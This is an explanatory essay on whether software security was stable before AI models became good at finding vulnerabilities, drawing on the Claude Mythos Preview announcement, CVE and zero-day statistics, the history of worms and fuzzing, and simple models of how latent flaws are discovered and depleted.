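# Is software security stable or turbulent, and how would AI-driven vulnerability discovery change it?

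## What does it mean to call software security stable?

Software security is the work of keeping attackers from misusing programs, and much of it is finding and fixing mistakes in code. Most mistakes are only a nuisance, but some, called vulnerabilities, let someone break a program's security, for instance by crashing a machine remotely or reading private data. For decades, people with rare skills did most of the searching for vulnerabilities, some to fix them and others to exploit them. Large language models have now become good at the same search. Specialists disagree about what will follow, and about whether software security was stable before AI.

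The best-known statement that software security was stable comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that the company at first gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers. The accompanying technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), says that after the transition to the Internet in the early 2000s, the field spent twenty years in a "relatively stable security equilibrium". New techniques had appeared, according to the post, but today's attacks were still "of the same shape as the attacks of 2006". This account of the past is a few sentences long and contains no figures. Carlini and colleagues also call the equilibrium "tenuous" and warn that language models could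 upend it. They expect a rough transition and then a new equilibrium in which defenders gain more from the models than attackers do.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, had used the same word ten months earlier in a rather different sense. His Blavatnik School of Government paper, *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, uses it to mean an "uneasy peace" in which there are plenty of damaging attacks but none of the mass-casualty catastrophes that politicians and magazines were predicting around 2010. Martin could be right and Carlini and colleagues wrong, or the reverse. To test either claim, we first need terms for specifying exactly what stayed the same.

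### The life of one flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls and routers run on it. In 1998 its programmers added a feature to their version of TCP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data reliably. The feature lets a receiving machine report which stretches of data have arrived, so the sender only has to resend the missing ones. The new code checked that the end of each reported stretch was within the permitted range, but did not check the start. This omission was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake and the way the code compared very large numbers, it let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP. The vulnerability was latent for 27 years, meaning that it was in the code but nobody was known to have found it. Carlini and colleagues then used the model Mythos Preview to search the OpenBSD code,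 and the model found the vulnerability.

A finder who wants a flaw fixed normally reports it privately and gives the maintainers some time before publishing it. (Anthropic's rule is 90 days plus 45.) The maintainers check the report, then write and release a fix, which users have to install. The whole process, from report to installed fix, is called remediation. Around the time the fix is released, the vulnerability usually gets a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. People who count vulnerabilities are mostly counting CVEs, and so only flaws that somebody found and chose to disclose.

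A bug becomes a vulnerability only when an attacker can use it. FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, contained a questionable piece of bookkeeping from 2003 that attackers could use only after programmers reorganised the surrounding code in 2010. To use a vulnerability, an attacker also needs an exploit, meaning working code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. Building an exploit is a separate skill from finding the flaw, a distinction central to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, found many flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a repeat of the experiment, though against a test version of the browser without its outer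 layers of defence.

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix is publicly available. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* explains that the name refers to users having no time to prepare. Usage varies a little, and Carlini and colleagues apply the word to any flaw that was undiscovered until they found it, whether or not anyone had attacked it. Once the maintainers release a fix, the flaw becomes an N-day for everybody who has not installed it. N-days are dangerous because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Mythos Preview built exploits from a CVE identifier and a reference to the repaired code, work that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw.

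A flaw therefore has more than one lifespan. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, separates the time a flaw spends in the source code from the time in which someone could exploit it, which runs from the release of the faulty version until a given user installs the fix. Release dates give only a lower bound on the exploitable period, since many users keep running old versions. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, gave typical durations for each stage in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021): 218 weeks before disclosure, 4.4 weeks for developers to produce and release a fix, 10 weeks to alert users to it, and one week to apply it in projects that do so. By these figures, more than nine-tenths of a vulnerability's life passes before disclosure, though GitHub warned that the 218 weeks is probably too high because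 advisories tend to list every version before the fixed one as affected. The 4.4 weeks for a fix looks more reliable, since *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found a median of 34 days in a different collection of source code.

### Counting flaws that nobody has found

If vulnerabilities spend most of their lives undiscovered, then the number discovered in a year may be a poor guide to the number that exist. A little accounting shows how poor. Call the vulnerabilities that are present in running software and that nobody has found the latent stock, $U$. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-accelerated discovery, describes its change over time as

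$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi$$

where $\eta$ is the rate at which people introduce new vulnerabilities, $d$ is the rate of discovery, and $\chi$ is the rate at which vulnerabilities vanish without anyone having found them, as when a company retires an old system or rewrites it. New vulnerabilities come from fresh code, and also from updated components and careless configuration. If $\eta$ were zero, searching would in time empty the stock. For software that people keep changing, $\eta$ is not zero.

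In the model, a discovered vulnerability leaves the latent stock and joins a backlog, where it waits for a fix. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their post, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still waiting. For a first calculation, suppose instead that every discovery leads at once to an installed fix, and that a body of software has 10,000 latent vulnerabilities. Each year programmers add 1,200, searchers find and fix 800, and another 100 disappear with retired systems. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

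| Year | Latent at start | Introduced | Found and fixed | Retired unfound | Latent at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 100 | 10,300 |
| 10 | 12,700 | 1,200 | 800 | 100 | 13,000 |
| 20 | 15,700 | 1,200 | 800 | 100 | 16,000 |
| 21, with a better tool | 16,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 100 | 14,700 |

Someone who watched only the discoveries would report twenty uneventful years, during which the latent stock grew by 60%. What changed underneath was the chance that searchers would find any particular flaw in a given year, which fell from 8% to about 5%, because the same amount of searching had more and more code to cover. Now let a better tool triple that chance. In year 21 discoveries jump from 800 to 2,400, although programmers are making no more mistakes than before, and the latent stock shrinks for the first time. The public count looks worst in the first year in which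 the software improves. (It improves only on the assumption that defenders do the finding and the fixing keeps up.)

The stock in this example has no tendency to return to any particular level, because the searchers find 800 flaws however many there are. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* instead assumes that discoveries are a share $\lambda$ of the stock, so more flaws mean more finds. If $\lambda$ and $\eta$ are constant and $\chi$ is ignored, the stock settles at $\eta/\lambda$, where discoveries exactly offset introductions. It returns to that level after any disturbance, which makes this a balance in the strict sense, unlike the flat line in the example. A tool that makes discovery $k$ times as effective lowers the level to $\eta/(k\lambda)$.

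Nobody can observe $U$ directly. The O'Reilly book chapter *When Will We Get Rid of All the Security Vulnerabilities?* gives an average of over 7,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities a year from 2005 to the time of writing, and adds that many more exist than are disclosed. This figure is a partial measure of $d$ and doesn't show whether the stock was rising or falling.

### Four meanings of "stable"

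In the simplest sense, software security is stable if some number that people track stays roughly level from year to year. Whether it counts as stable then depends on which number is chosen. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings on to software vendors, gives each vendor 120 days to produce a fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, took 1,417 of the programme's advisories and found that the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The deadline may have helped to keep that figure level, but it is about as steady as any in the field. Other numbers changed a great deal over the same period. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 came to more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement.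 Microsoft's monthly release of fixes for November 2026 alone covered 1,093 vulnerabilities, according to CERIAS, Purdue University's centre for security research. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reported that the time to exploit, the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack, had fallen from ten months to three hours in five years.

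The equilibrium Martin describes is one in which harm stays bounded. Harm still varies widely from year to year. In six weeks of 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which Martin attributes to North Korea and Russia, did more than $10 billion of damage and disrupted critical services around the world. Martin gives three reasons why the harm had a limit. First, societies do not entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, planes already in the air landed using backup communications and manual flying. Second, only a few states can mount the most destructive operations, and they have reasons to hold back. Third, the tools that help attackers also help defenders. The argument is weakest for hospitals. Martin cites an estimate that ransomware, which locks an organisation's systems until it pays, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare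 patients in the United States from 2016 to 2021. Harm that is bounded in this sense can still be great, and it can rise for years without reaching catastrophe.

A third meaning is return to balance after a shock, as with an equilibrium in physics or economics, or the resting level $\eta/\lambda$ in the model above. The evidence for it is a pattern of attacks that flourish and then fade. Elze (2026) describes several in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*. Criminals once rented ready-made kits that broke into computers through browser plug-ins such as Java and Flash, but that business ended when the plug-ins disappeared. Thieves took card numbers from the memory of shop tills at Target, Home Depot and other retailers until chip cards and stronger encryption made the data much less useful. Elze argues that in each case a change in the design of the systems made the old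 attack unprofitable, and that faster patching alone would not have done so. Carlini and colleagues cite a similar precedent. When fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input and watch for crashes, first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but they also became a standard tool of defence.

Such a return is possible only if the shock ends. In The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box*, Steve Blank argues that a single round of new defences can absorb a sudden jump in attacks, but not attacks that keep growing exponentially. In that case, he says, there is "no stable equilibrium to return to" and defenders must raise their spending as fast as the offence grows. He still hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually bring a new equilibrium.

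A fourth kind of stability would be for the kind of attack to stay the same, and Elze's history shows that this can fail even while the return to balance holds. After each defeat the attackers moved on, from plug-ins to document macros, scripts and the legitimate administrative tools already on office computers. Whether the attacks of 2026 have the same "shape" as those of 2006 depends on whether one compares the coding errors or the attackers and their methods. On coding errors, Carlini and colleagues have support from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which notes that most of the flaws people discover each year are variants of known patterns and that a wholly new class is uncommon. Healey sees a change in the attackers and their methods. In the era of the great worms, up to about 2004, most incidents happened because systems were so vulnerable that attackers had little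 need to deceive anyone. Then Microsoft overhauled its software, layered defences spread, and professional criminals and intelligence agencies arrived, who relied much more on stealth and deception. Healey dates that arrival to the mid-2000s, roughly when the claimed twenty years begin, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Some disagreement remains because the ransomware gangs and supply-chain attacks on Healey's list mostly came later.

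Conversely, harm can rise while the methods of attack stay familiar. Fraud by deception is an old crime, but reported online losses to it grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to American Internet-crime figures that a reader cited in reply to Saxe's *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. Little of this fraud has to do with software flaws.

### Four accounts of what AI is changing

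Carlini and colleagues gave the disrupted-stability account, in which security was in rough balance from the mid-2000s, AI upsets that balance, and a new one will follow. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) adds a mechanism by arguing that organisations could cope by patching one flaw after another as long as the labour of human experts limited how fast flaws surfaced, and that AI has removed this limit. The account relies on security returning to balance, and its picture of the past also relies on the kind of attack staying the same.

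According to the never-stable account, software security only appeared calm. Gene Spafford, in CERIAS's *New Myths for Old* (2026), blames decades of shipping hurried code and patching it afterwards for an "enormous backlog of technical debt" that AI tools are now exposing. Timothée Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, likewise argues that critical vulnerabilities stayed abundant because searchers had too little labour to look everywhere. APNIC describes the same bottleneck but interprets what lay behind it in the opposite way. On the never-stable account, there was never a balance to return to, and steady vulnerability counts show only that searching was steady.

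Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan gave a version of the gradual-change account in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security). They called Mythos "a real but incremental step" in a long series, and warned that people overlook large changes that come in small steps because each step resets their idea of what is normal. In this account, "steady counts" has to mean that the trend is steady while the level rises. Thomas Ptacek instead forecast a "step function" within months in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*.

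The attacker-limited account holds that attackers' incentives, labour and access keep harm bounded, so it is compatible with almost any number of latent vulnerabilities. Saxe argues that most attackers already get what they want through phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws, so a larger supply of unknown vulnerabilities would not by itself produce many more attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* describes the same restraint from the victims' side and notes that firms with old software and few security staff may have assumed, not unreasonably, that nobody had enough to gain by attacking them.

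## Was software security stable before AI could find vulnerabilities well?

Before the supposed calm, between 1999 and 2004, worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next) disrupted large parts of the Internet every few months. Code Red and Nimda struck in 2001, SQL Slammer in January 2003 and Blaster that August. Slammer only copied itself, without stealing or deleting anything, but it infected essentially every vulnerable machine within ten minutes and sent out so many copies that it overloaded networks. Healey, then on an investment bank's security team, recalls that the bank disconnected from the Internet for a week after Slammer so that staff could patch its machines.

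The worms could spread without selecting targets because most computers ran the same Microsoft software and so had the same vulnerabilities. Many of these were already public. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw behind Slammer six months before the worm appeared, and a fix for the one behind Blaster almost four weeks before. These flaws were N-days, and the worms did their damage because people were slow to install the fixes. Healey cites an estimate by Tom Johansmeyer that the worms caused more than $250 billion of economic losses from 1999 to 2004, in 2025 dollars, or over $40 billion a year. Estimating such losses requires putting a price on millions of hours of interrupted work, so the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

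Customers and policymakers pressed Microsoft to change. In early 2002 the company took 8,500 employees off new Windows features, and its security engineers spent two months retraining staff to design secure software. Slammer and Blaster still spread afterward, because retraining programmers did not fix the software that people had already installed. Users benefited as they replaced old versions. An update to Windows XP in August 2004 also switched on a firewall by default, which blocked the unsolicited connections that a worm like Blaster needed.

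### Healey's two ages

Healey bases a theory of the whole period on this episode. Attackers can rely on vulnerability, meaning weaknesses in the target's systems, or on deception, which includes hiding in a network. Exploiting vulnerability lets them attack at scale, which suits anyone who doesn't much care whom they hit. Deception suits an intelligence agency that wants particular information from a well-guarded network.

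On this theory, vulnerability dominated until about 2004. Patient espionage, such as the Moonlight Maze intrusions of the late 1990s, was rare, and so were thefts like Vladimir Levin's of $10 million from Citibank in 1994. Most intruders were amateurs who broke in for amusement or bragging rights, since they had no easy way to turn a break-in into money. The White House held its first cybersecurity summit because a teenager had attacked Amazon, eBay and Yahoo! by flooding their sites with traffic.

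In the next age, deception mattered as well. Healey attributes the change to Microsoft's overhaul, the spread of layered defences (largely a response to Chinese espionage) and the rise of professional criminals and state agencies. Vulnerabilities still drove the attacks that reached thousands of victims at once, and Healey expects AI to make them dominant again for a time.

The theory fits the timing, though Healey concedes that any account built on one or two factors oversimplifies. Several of the worms on Healey's own list, including ILOVEYOU and MyDoom, spread mainly through crude deception, by getting people to open an email attachment. Better software and layered defences made attacks harder, while the rise of the professionals changed what attackers wanted, since a worm that brings down a network is little use to someone spying on it. Healey does not draw out this difference. If the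 worms stopped mainly because attackers lost interest in them, then the software may have stayed nearly as weak as before and the calm depended on attackers' choices, which would favour the attacker-limited account.

### Harm from 2005 to 2025

Internet-wide worms did become rare. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008, but its makers hardly used them. The next worms to cause worldwide disruption were WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, thirteen years after the last of the great worms in 2004. Like Blaster, both used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, in this case two months before WannaCry. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* lists WannaCry among the most damaging attacks of the past decade that exploited software flaws. But even if Johansmeyer's estimate is four times too high, the worms of 1999 to 2004 did several times as much damage as Martin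 attributes to WannaCry and NotPetya combined.

Other shocks came from flaws in components that many products shared. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was a missing check in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in a popular Java logging library. An attacker could take over a machine by getting a program to log a particular line of text. Healey counts both among the flaws that drove waves of intrusions.

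Earlier in 2021, Chinese espionage groups had used four zero-days in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022), a review for the security company Mandiant, reports that some groups seemed to choose their targets carefully while others broke into tens of thousands of servers in virtually every industry and region. The American Justice Department obtained an unprecedented court order that let law enforcement enter victims' computers and remove the intruders' software. In 2023 the extortion gang Cl0p used a zero-day in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes a similar campaign under the Cl0p name against companies that used Oracle's business software, which began weeks before Oracle had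 a fix.

Ransomware gave criminals the easy income that the worm writers had lacked. Sadowski reported that ransomware attacks had grown significantly in number and impact, and that ransomware gangs had used zero-days more from 2019 onwards. By 2021 nearly one in three identified attackers using zero-days was after money, compared with a small proportion from 2014 to 2018. The gangs were by then making enough money to buy the skills they lacked, and had specialised enough to divide up the work.

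Harm over the twenty years was therefore bounded in Martin's sense, because there was no mass-casualty catastrophe, but it was not steady. Sudden worldwide disruptions became less frequent, while ordinary break-ins became a growing business. It is hard to say whether total losses rose or fell, because figures from different years were calculated using different methods.

People may remember software security as stable partly because the response to flaws was orderly, which is possible even when software is full of undiscovered flaws. Dash (2026) recalls in *Y2K 2.0* that after discoveries such as Heartbleed and xz (a back door planted in a compression program and noticed by an engineer in 2024), vendors and open-source developers generally worked together on fixes and then informed the public in a deliberate way. Dash argues that this routine is now breaking down because serious flaws arrive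 too quickly.

### What the CVE counts measure

Yearly CVE totals might show whether the supply of vulnerabilities was steady. The longest series is from *Vulnerability Insights*, a page by Deepinfo, which sells vulnerability data. Its totals are higher than the official ones, apparently because they include identifiers that the CVE catalogue later rejected. In the table below, the official totals for 2016 to 2023 and the numbers of organizations that assign CVE identifiers are from the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). The official totals for 2024 and 2025 are sums of the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

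| Year | Deepinfo | Published records | Bodies that assign CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5,010 | – | – |
| 2006 | 6,659 | – | – |
| 2007 | 6,596 | – | – |
| 2008 | 5,664 | – | – |
| 2009 | 5,778 | – | – |
| 2010 | 4,667 | – | – |
| 2011 | 4,172 | – | – |
| 2012 | 5,351 | – | – |
| 2013 | 5,324 | – | – |
| 2014 | 8,008 | – | – |
| 2015 | 6,595 | – | – |
| 2016 | 6,517 | 6,457 | 24 |
| 2017 | 18,113 | 14,644 | 78 |
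| 2018 | 18,154 | 16,510 | 90 |
| 2019 | 18,938 | 17,308 | 106 |
| 2020 | 19,222 | 18,364 | 144 |
| 2021 | 21,950 | 20,161 | 209 |
| 2022 | 26,431 | 25,059 | 263 |
| 2023 | 30,949 | 28,961 | 354 |
| 2024 | 40,704 | 39,718 | 408 (September) |
| 2025 | 49,972 | 47,801 | – |

The Daily Swig (2019) described the totals from 2005 to 2016 as moving within a narrow range. The range was not that narrow, since the count nearly doubled between 2011 and 2014, but there was no strong trend over those eleven years. The official total then more than doubled in 2017.

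The jump was mostly due to administrative changes. Until 2016 MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the catalogue, assigned almost all the identifiers. Few other bodies could assign them. SecAlerts counts 23 in 2005, and the CVE Program gives 24 for 2016 (though another passage of its report has 45). In October 2016 the programme began requiring these bodies to publish their own records, and it started recruiting many more bodies. In 2017 they produced half of all records, up from none in 2016.

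According to Rapid7's *CVE 100K* (2018), vulnerability discovery had grown steadily since 1999, while CVE assignments stayed flat or drifted down because MITRE and its partner could not keep up. The report found that neither a sudden decline in software quality in 2017 nor a sudden improvement in researchers' ability to find flaws adequately explained that year's CVE numbers. Rapid7 is a security company that became one of the first outsiders allowed to assign CVEs for other companies' products. According to jericho.blog's *Before you publish your end-of-year vulnerability statistics* (2017), a letter from a congressional committee in March 2017 added to the pressure on MITRE. The same post reports that VulnDB, a commercial database, had 7,815 distinct vulnerabilities from 2017 that had no CVE.

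The flat count before 2016 is therefore poor evidence that software security was stable. It doesn't even show that the search for vulnerabilities was steady, because an office working at full capacity would also produce a flat count while its backlog grew.

Later increases have similar problems. In 2021 two companies that specialise in flaws in WordPress, the website software, gained the right to assign CVEs. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gained it in February 2024. They assign CVEs very freely, on the principle that almost any bug might matter for security, and they published about 4,450 in 2024, equal to two-fifths of that year's increase. Some researchers also collect CVEs for their own sake. jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026) describes hobbyists who release the same code several times under different names, and researchers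 who then request a new CVE for each copy.

The same post gives figures from VulnDB that help estimate how much of the rise was real. VulnDB applies one policy about what counts as a single vulnerability, and it includes flaws without CVEs. It recorded 26,235 vulnerabilities in 2020 and 44,146 in 2025. That rise of about 68% is much smaller than the 160% rise in published CVE records over the same period, but it is still far from steady. The post's author helps maintain VulnDB and so has some interest in the contrast.

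In Deepinfo's table, the number of CVEs rated critical stayed between about 4,200 and 4,600 each year from 2022 to 2025, while the total nearly doubled. Much of the growth came from less dangerous or very familiar mistakes. The Stack reported that over 8,000 of the CVEs of 2025 were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker insert code into a web page that other people will open, and which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. But the number of CVEs rated high, the next level down from critical, also rose by more than half between 2022 and 2025.

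### Zero-day attacks

Record-keeping practices are less likely to inflate counts of zero-day attacks than counts of CVEs, because a zero-day attack requires someone to have used the flaw against a real target. Google has published the best-known counts. Its Project Zero team began tracking these attacks in mid-2014, Mandiant kept a separate count that went back to 2012, and the two efforts merged after Google bought Mandiant.

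| Year | Project Zero | Mandiant | Google's joint count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | 32 | – |
| 2020 | 25 | – | – |
| 2021 | 58 | 80 | 106 |
| 2022 | – | – | 63 |
| 2023 | – | – | 97, later 100 |
| 2024 | – | – | 75, later 78 |
| 2025 | – | – | 90 |

The joint counts for 2021 and 2023 are from Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024), and those for 2022 and 2024 are from SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* (2025). The later revisions are from Charrier and colleagues, who also call 2023 the record year. This implies that Google has since lowered its figure for 2021.

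Charrier and colleagues see a "trend toward stabilization" in a range of 60 to 100 a year. This is probably the best quantitative support for the stable period that the disrupted-stability account describes, but the range is wide. The numbers have also stayed within it for only five years, starting in 2021, after a sharp rise from much lower levels.

It is uncertain whether attackers used far more zero-days in 2021 than in earlier years. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) attributes most of the rise in recorded zero-days to better detection and more openness. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting such attacks rose from 10 to 20, and software makers caught 17 attacks on their own products, up from five. Apple and Google's Android team had also just begun to label the flaws that attackers were already using. Without those labels, the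 public would probably never have heard of 12 of the 58 zero-days recorded that year. The other 46 would still be well above the count for any earlier year in Project Zero's series, so labelling alone cannot explain the rise.

Sadowski accepted that detection had improved but gave more weight to real growth in attacks, because there was more software to attack and more companies were selling exploits to governments. Stone pointed out that attackers don't reveal which of their zero-days are still undetected. If Stone is right that better detection was the main cause of the increase, the low numbers before 2021 were undercounts of unknown size, and nobody can tell whether the true number of attacks rose, fell or stayed level.

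### Fuzzing as an earlier shock

Fuzzing made software flaws much easier to find before AI did. In the late 1980s Barton Miller and students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities, a method they called fuzzing, and about a quarter or more of the programs crashed or hung. The method was limited at first because most programs reject random input at an early check, so the fuzzer never reaches the code behind it. In 2013 Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches. It keeps inputs that reach new code and tries variations on them, so it can get deeper into the program without being given the input format. In 2016, more than 25 years after Miller's experiment, Google launched OSS-Fuzz in response to the Heartbleed vulnerability. The service runs fuzzers continuously on important open-source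 software.

Fuzzing replaced a good deal of expert labour with computer time for one class of mistake, those that corrupt memory and make a program crash. Mayhem, a more elaborate system, combined fuzzing with a method that works out which input would lead a program down a given path. By 2014, according to Healey, it had found nearly 14,000 distinct vulnerabilities in Debian, a popular version of Linux, and narrowed them down to 250 that were new and deserved priority. Mayhem later won an autonomous hacking competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

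The larger number is well above the CVE total for all of 2014, yet the CVE count fell in each of the next two years. The catalogue could not absorb results on that scale, and most were evidently not urgent. Mayhem also needed a dedicated team and a specialised supercomputer, so few people could have copied it. These practical limits slowed the shock and gave defenders time to adopt the tools.

Fuzzing missed many kinds of vulnerability. A fuzzer usually detects a flaw when the program crashes, but a program with a logic flaw may run normally while giving an unauthorized user administrator rights. Anthropic lists such bypasses among the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found, along with a case in which the Linux kernel reveals, by design, an address that its other defences depend on keeping secret. A fuzzer would detect nothing unusual in either case.

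Even when a fuzzer does find a flaw, it may not show how serious the flaw is. In 2024 the kernel fuzzer Syzkaller reported an error in the Linux firewall code as an improper read of memory, because its detector flags only the first bad access. The same error also let an attacker change memory. Mythos Preview, starting from that report, turned the flaw into an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of under $1,000. (The developers had already fixed it, so this was a demonstration.)

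Many commercial products also seem not to have received the attention that browsers did. Browsers, which their makers fuzz heavily, accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days of 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues see this as a sign that browser hardening is working, though they add that attackers may also have become better at hiding. The equipment companies use to run and protect their networks still had elementary flaws, such as running text from an outsider as a command. This pattern is consistent with attackers moving from well-tested to less-tested software, but the counts cannot prove that fuzzing was the reason.

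Security seems to have returned to balance after some of these shocks. The worms faded within a few years. Fuzzing became an ordinary part of development, and no one has traced a lasting surge in attacks to it. Both cases support Carlini and colleagues, who expect defenders to come out ahead again. But fuzzing spread slowly and dealt with one family of errors, so it is a weak guide to AI tools, which spread in months and can also reason about a program's logic. Ransomware is a counterexample from the same period. Financially motivated criminals used nine zero-days in 2025, nearly matching the high of ten in 2023, and their trade showed no sign of fading.

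The slow pace of these changes may explain why practitioners felt in control. In SC Media's *What ‘Secure Code’ means in the AI world*, Uzair Gadit, the founder of a security company, writes that until about two years earlier, teams could reasonably believe that enough review and testing would make software stable, meaning sufficiently secure "within the limits of available knowledge". That qualification matters because better tools expanded the knowledge, exposing flaws that were already in the code.

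### Were the attacks the same?

The last sense of stability is that the kind of attack stays the same, and Stone's review of 2021 supports this in detail. Of the 58 zero-days, 39 were memory corruption, which has been the standard way to attack software for decades, and Stone judged only two of the 58 to be novel. Some were close copies of earlier ones. For example, a flaw in how Chrome handled audio repeated the pattern of one that attackers had used in 2019, in which two parts of the program could use the same memory at the same time because nothing locked it. The first zero-day detected in 2022 got around an incomplete fix for one from 2021.

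Carlini and colleagues present this sort of continuity as part of an equilibrium, but Stone saw it as a failure. If defenders had made the old techniques useless, attackers would have had to invent new ones, and the lack of new techniques showed that they did not need to. On this reading, the continuity is evidence that software security was never stable, because attackers could keep exploiting the same kinds of mistakes for twenty years.

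Attackers' targets changed much more than the mistakes they exploited. Adobe Flash accounted for nearly a fifth of the zero-days Mandiant recorded from 2012 to 2017, and then attacks on it dwindled as Adobe retired the product. A Windows component that handles graphics and on-screen windows accounted for 75% of Windows zero-days in 2019 and 20% in 2021, after Microsoft had worked for years to make it harder to exploit. In 2025, 43 of the 90 zero-days were in products made for businesses, and about half of those 43 were in security and networking equipment.

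The attackers changed too. In 2025, for the first time since they began keeping track, Google's analysts attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools to governments, than to traditional state-run espionage groups. Most of the coding errors behind the attacks of 2025 were of kinds that programmers already knew in 2006, but ransomware gangs and the spyware market were much less familiar then.

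## Do programs run out of vulnerabilities as they are found and fixed?

Fixing a vulnerability permanently removes it from the copies of the program that receive the fix. After decades of searching and fixing, an old program might therefore have few vulnerabilities left. This is called depletion, a lasting fall in the number of latent vulnerabilities because people fix them faster than programmers add new ones. Attackers were still succeeding with old techniques in 2021, as Stone complained, but an attacker needs only a few flaws, so that success does not show how many remained.

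Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so researchers track how often people find new ones. A falling discovery rate may mean that few flaws are left, that the remaining ones are hard to find, or that people have stopped looking.

### Why discovery slows down

Suppose that people search a program at a steady pace, that they fix every flaw they find, and that programmers add no new code. Some flaws are easier to find than others, so let flaw $i$ have its own discovery rate $r_i$. The chance that it is still undiscovered after time $t$ is $e^{-r_i t}$, and the expected number of discoveries per year at that time is

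$$D(t) = \sum_i r_i e^{-r_i t}$$

If all $N$ flaws are equally hard to find, this becomes $N r e^{-rt}$, which declines exponentially. With $r$ at 0.5 a year, discoveries would halve every 1.4 years, and less than 1% of the flaws would remain after ten years. The rate of discovery would then accurately indicate how many flaws were left.

Real flaws vary enormously in how easily they are triggered. Almost any user will trigger some of them in the first week, while others need several rare conditions at once. In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out how this variation affects the sum. They wanted to explain a pattern that a researcher named Adams had measured in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. The chance that the next test would fail had fallen much more slowly than exponentially, roughly as $k/t$ for some constant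 $k$.

Their proof borrows from thermodynamics, but the main idea needs only the formula above. A very easy flaw contributes almost nothing to $D(t)$ because somebody has probably found it already, and a very hard one adds almost nothing because it so rarely turns up. The contribution $r e^{-rt}$ is largest when $r = 1/t$, where it equals $1/(et)$, or about $0.37/t$. So at any time, most discoveries are of flaws whose rate is somewhere near $1/t$. If the rates range evenly over many orders of magnitude, searchers always have slightly harder flaws left to find, and the contributions sum to $k/t$.

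With $k = 100$, searchers would find about 69 flaws between years 1 and 2, another 69 between years 2 and 4, and another 69 between years 4 and 8. Each doubling of total effort yields the same number of flaws. Time here stands for the amount of searching, so twice as many searchers would do the same amount in half the time. Brady and colleagues connect this to a rule that engineers of safety-critical systems already accepted: to be confident that a program will run for 10,000 hours between failures, you have to test it for at least 10,000 hours.

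### A quiet program with 970 flaws

An example with only two kinds of flaw, again using invented numbers, shows the danger. A program starts with 100 easy flaws, each with a discovery rate of 1 a year, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.01. After three years, a new tool makes the hard flaws 50 times easier to find. The table shows the discovery rates at each moment listed.

| Years of searching | Easy flaws found per year | Hard flaws found per year | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left |
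|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 37 | 9.9 | 37 | 990 |
| 2 | 14 | 9.8 | 14 | 980 |
| 3 | 5 | 9.7 | 5 | 970 |
| 3, with the new tool | 5 | 485 | 5 | 970 |
| 4.4 | 1 | 243 | 1 | 485 |
| 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

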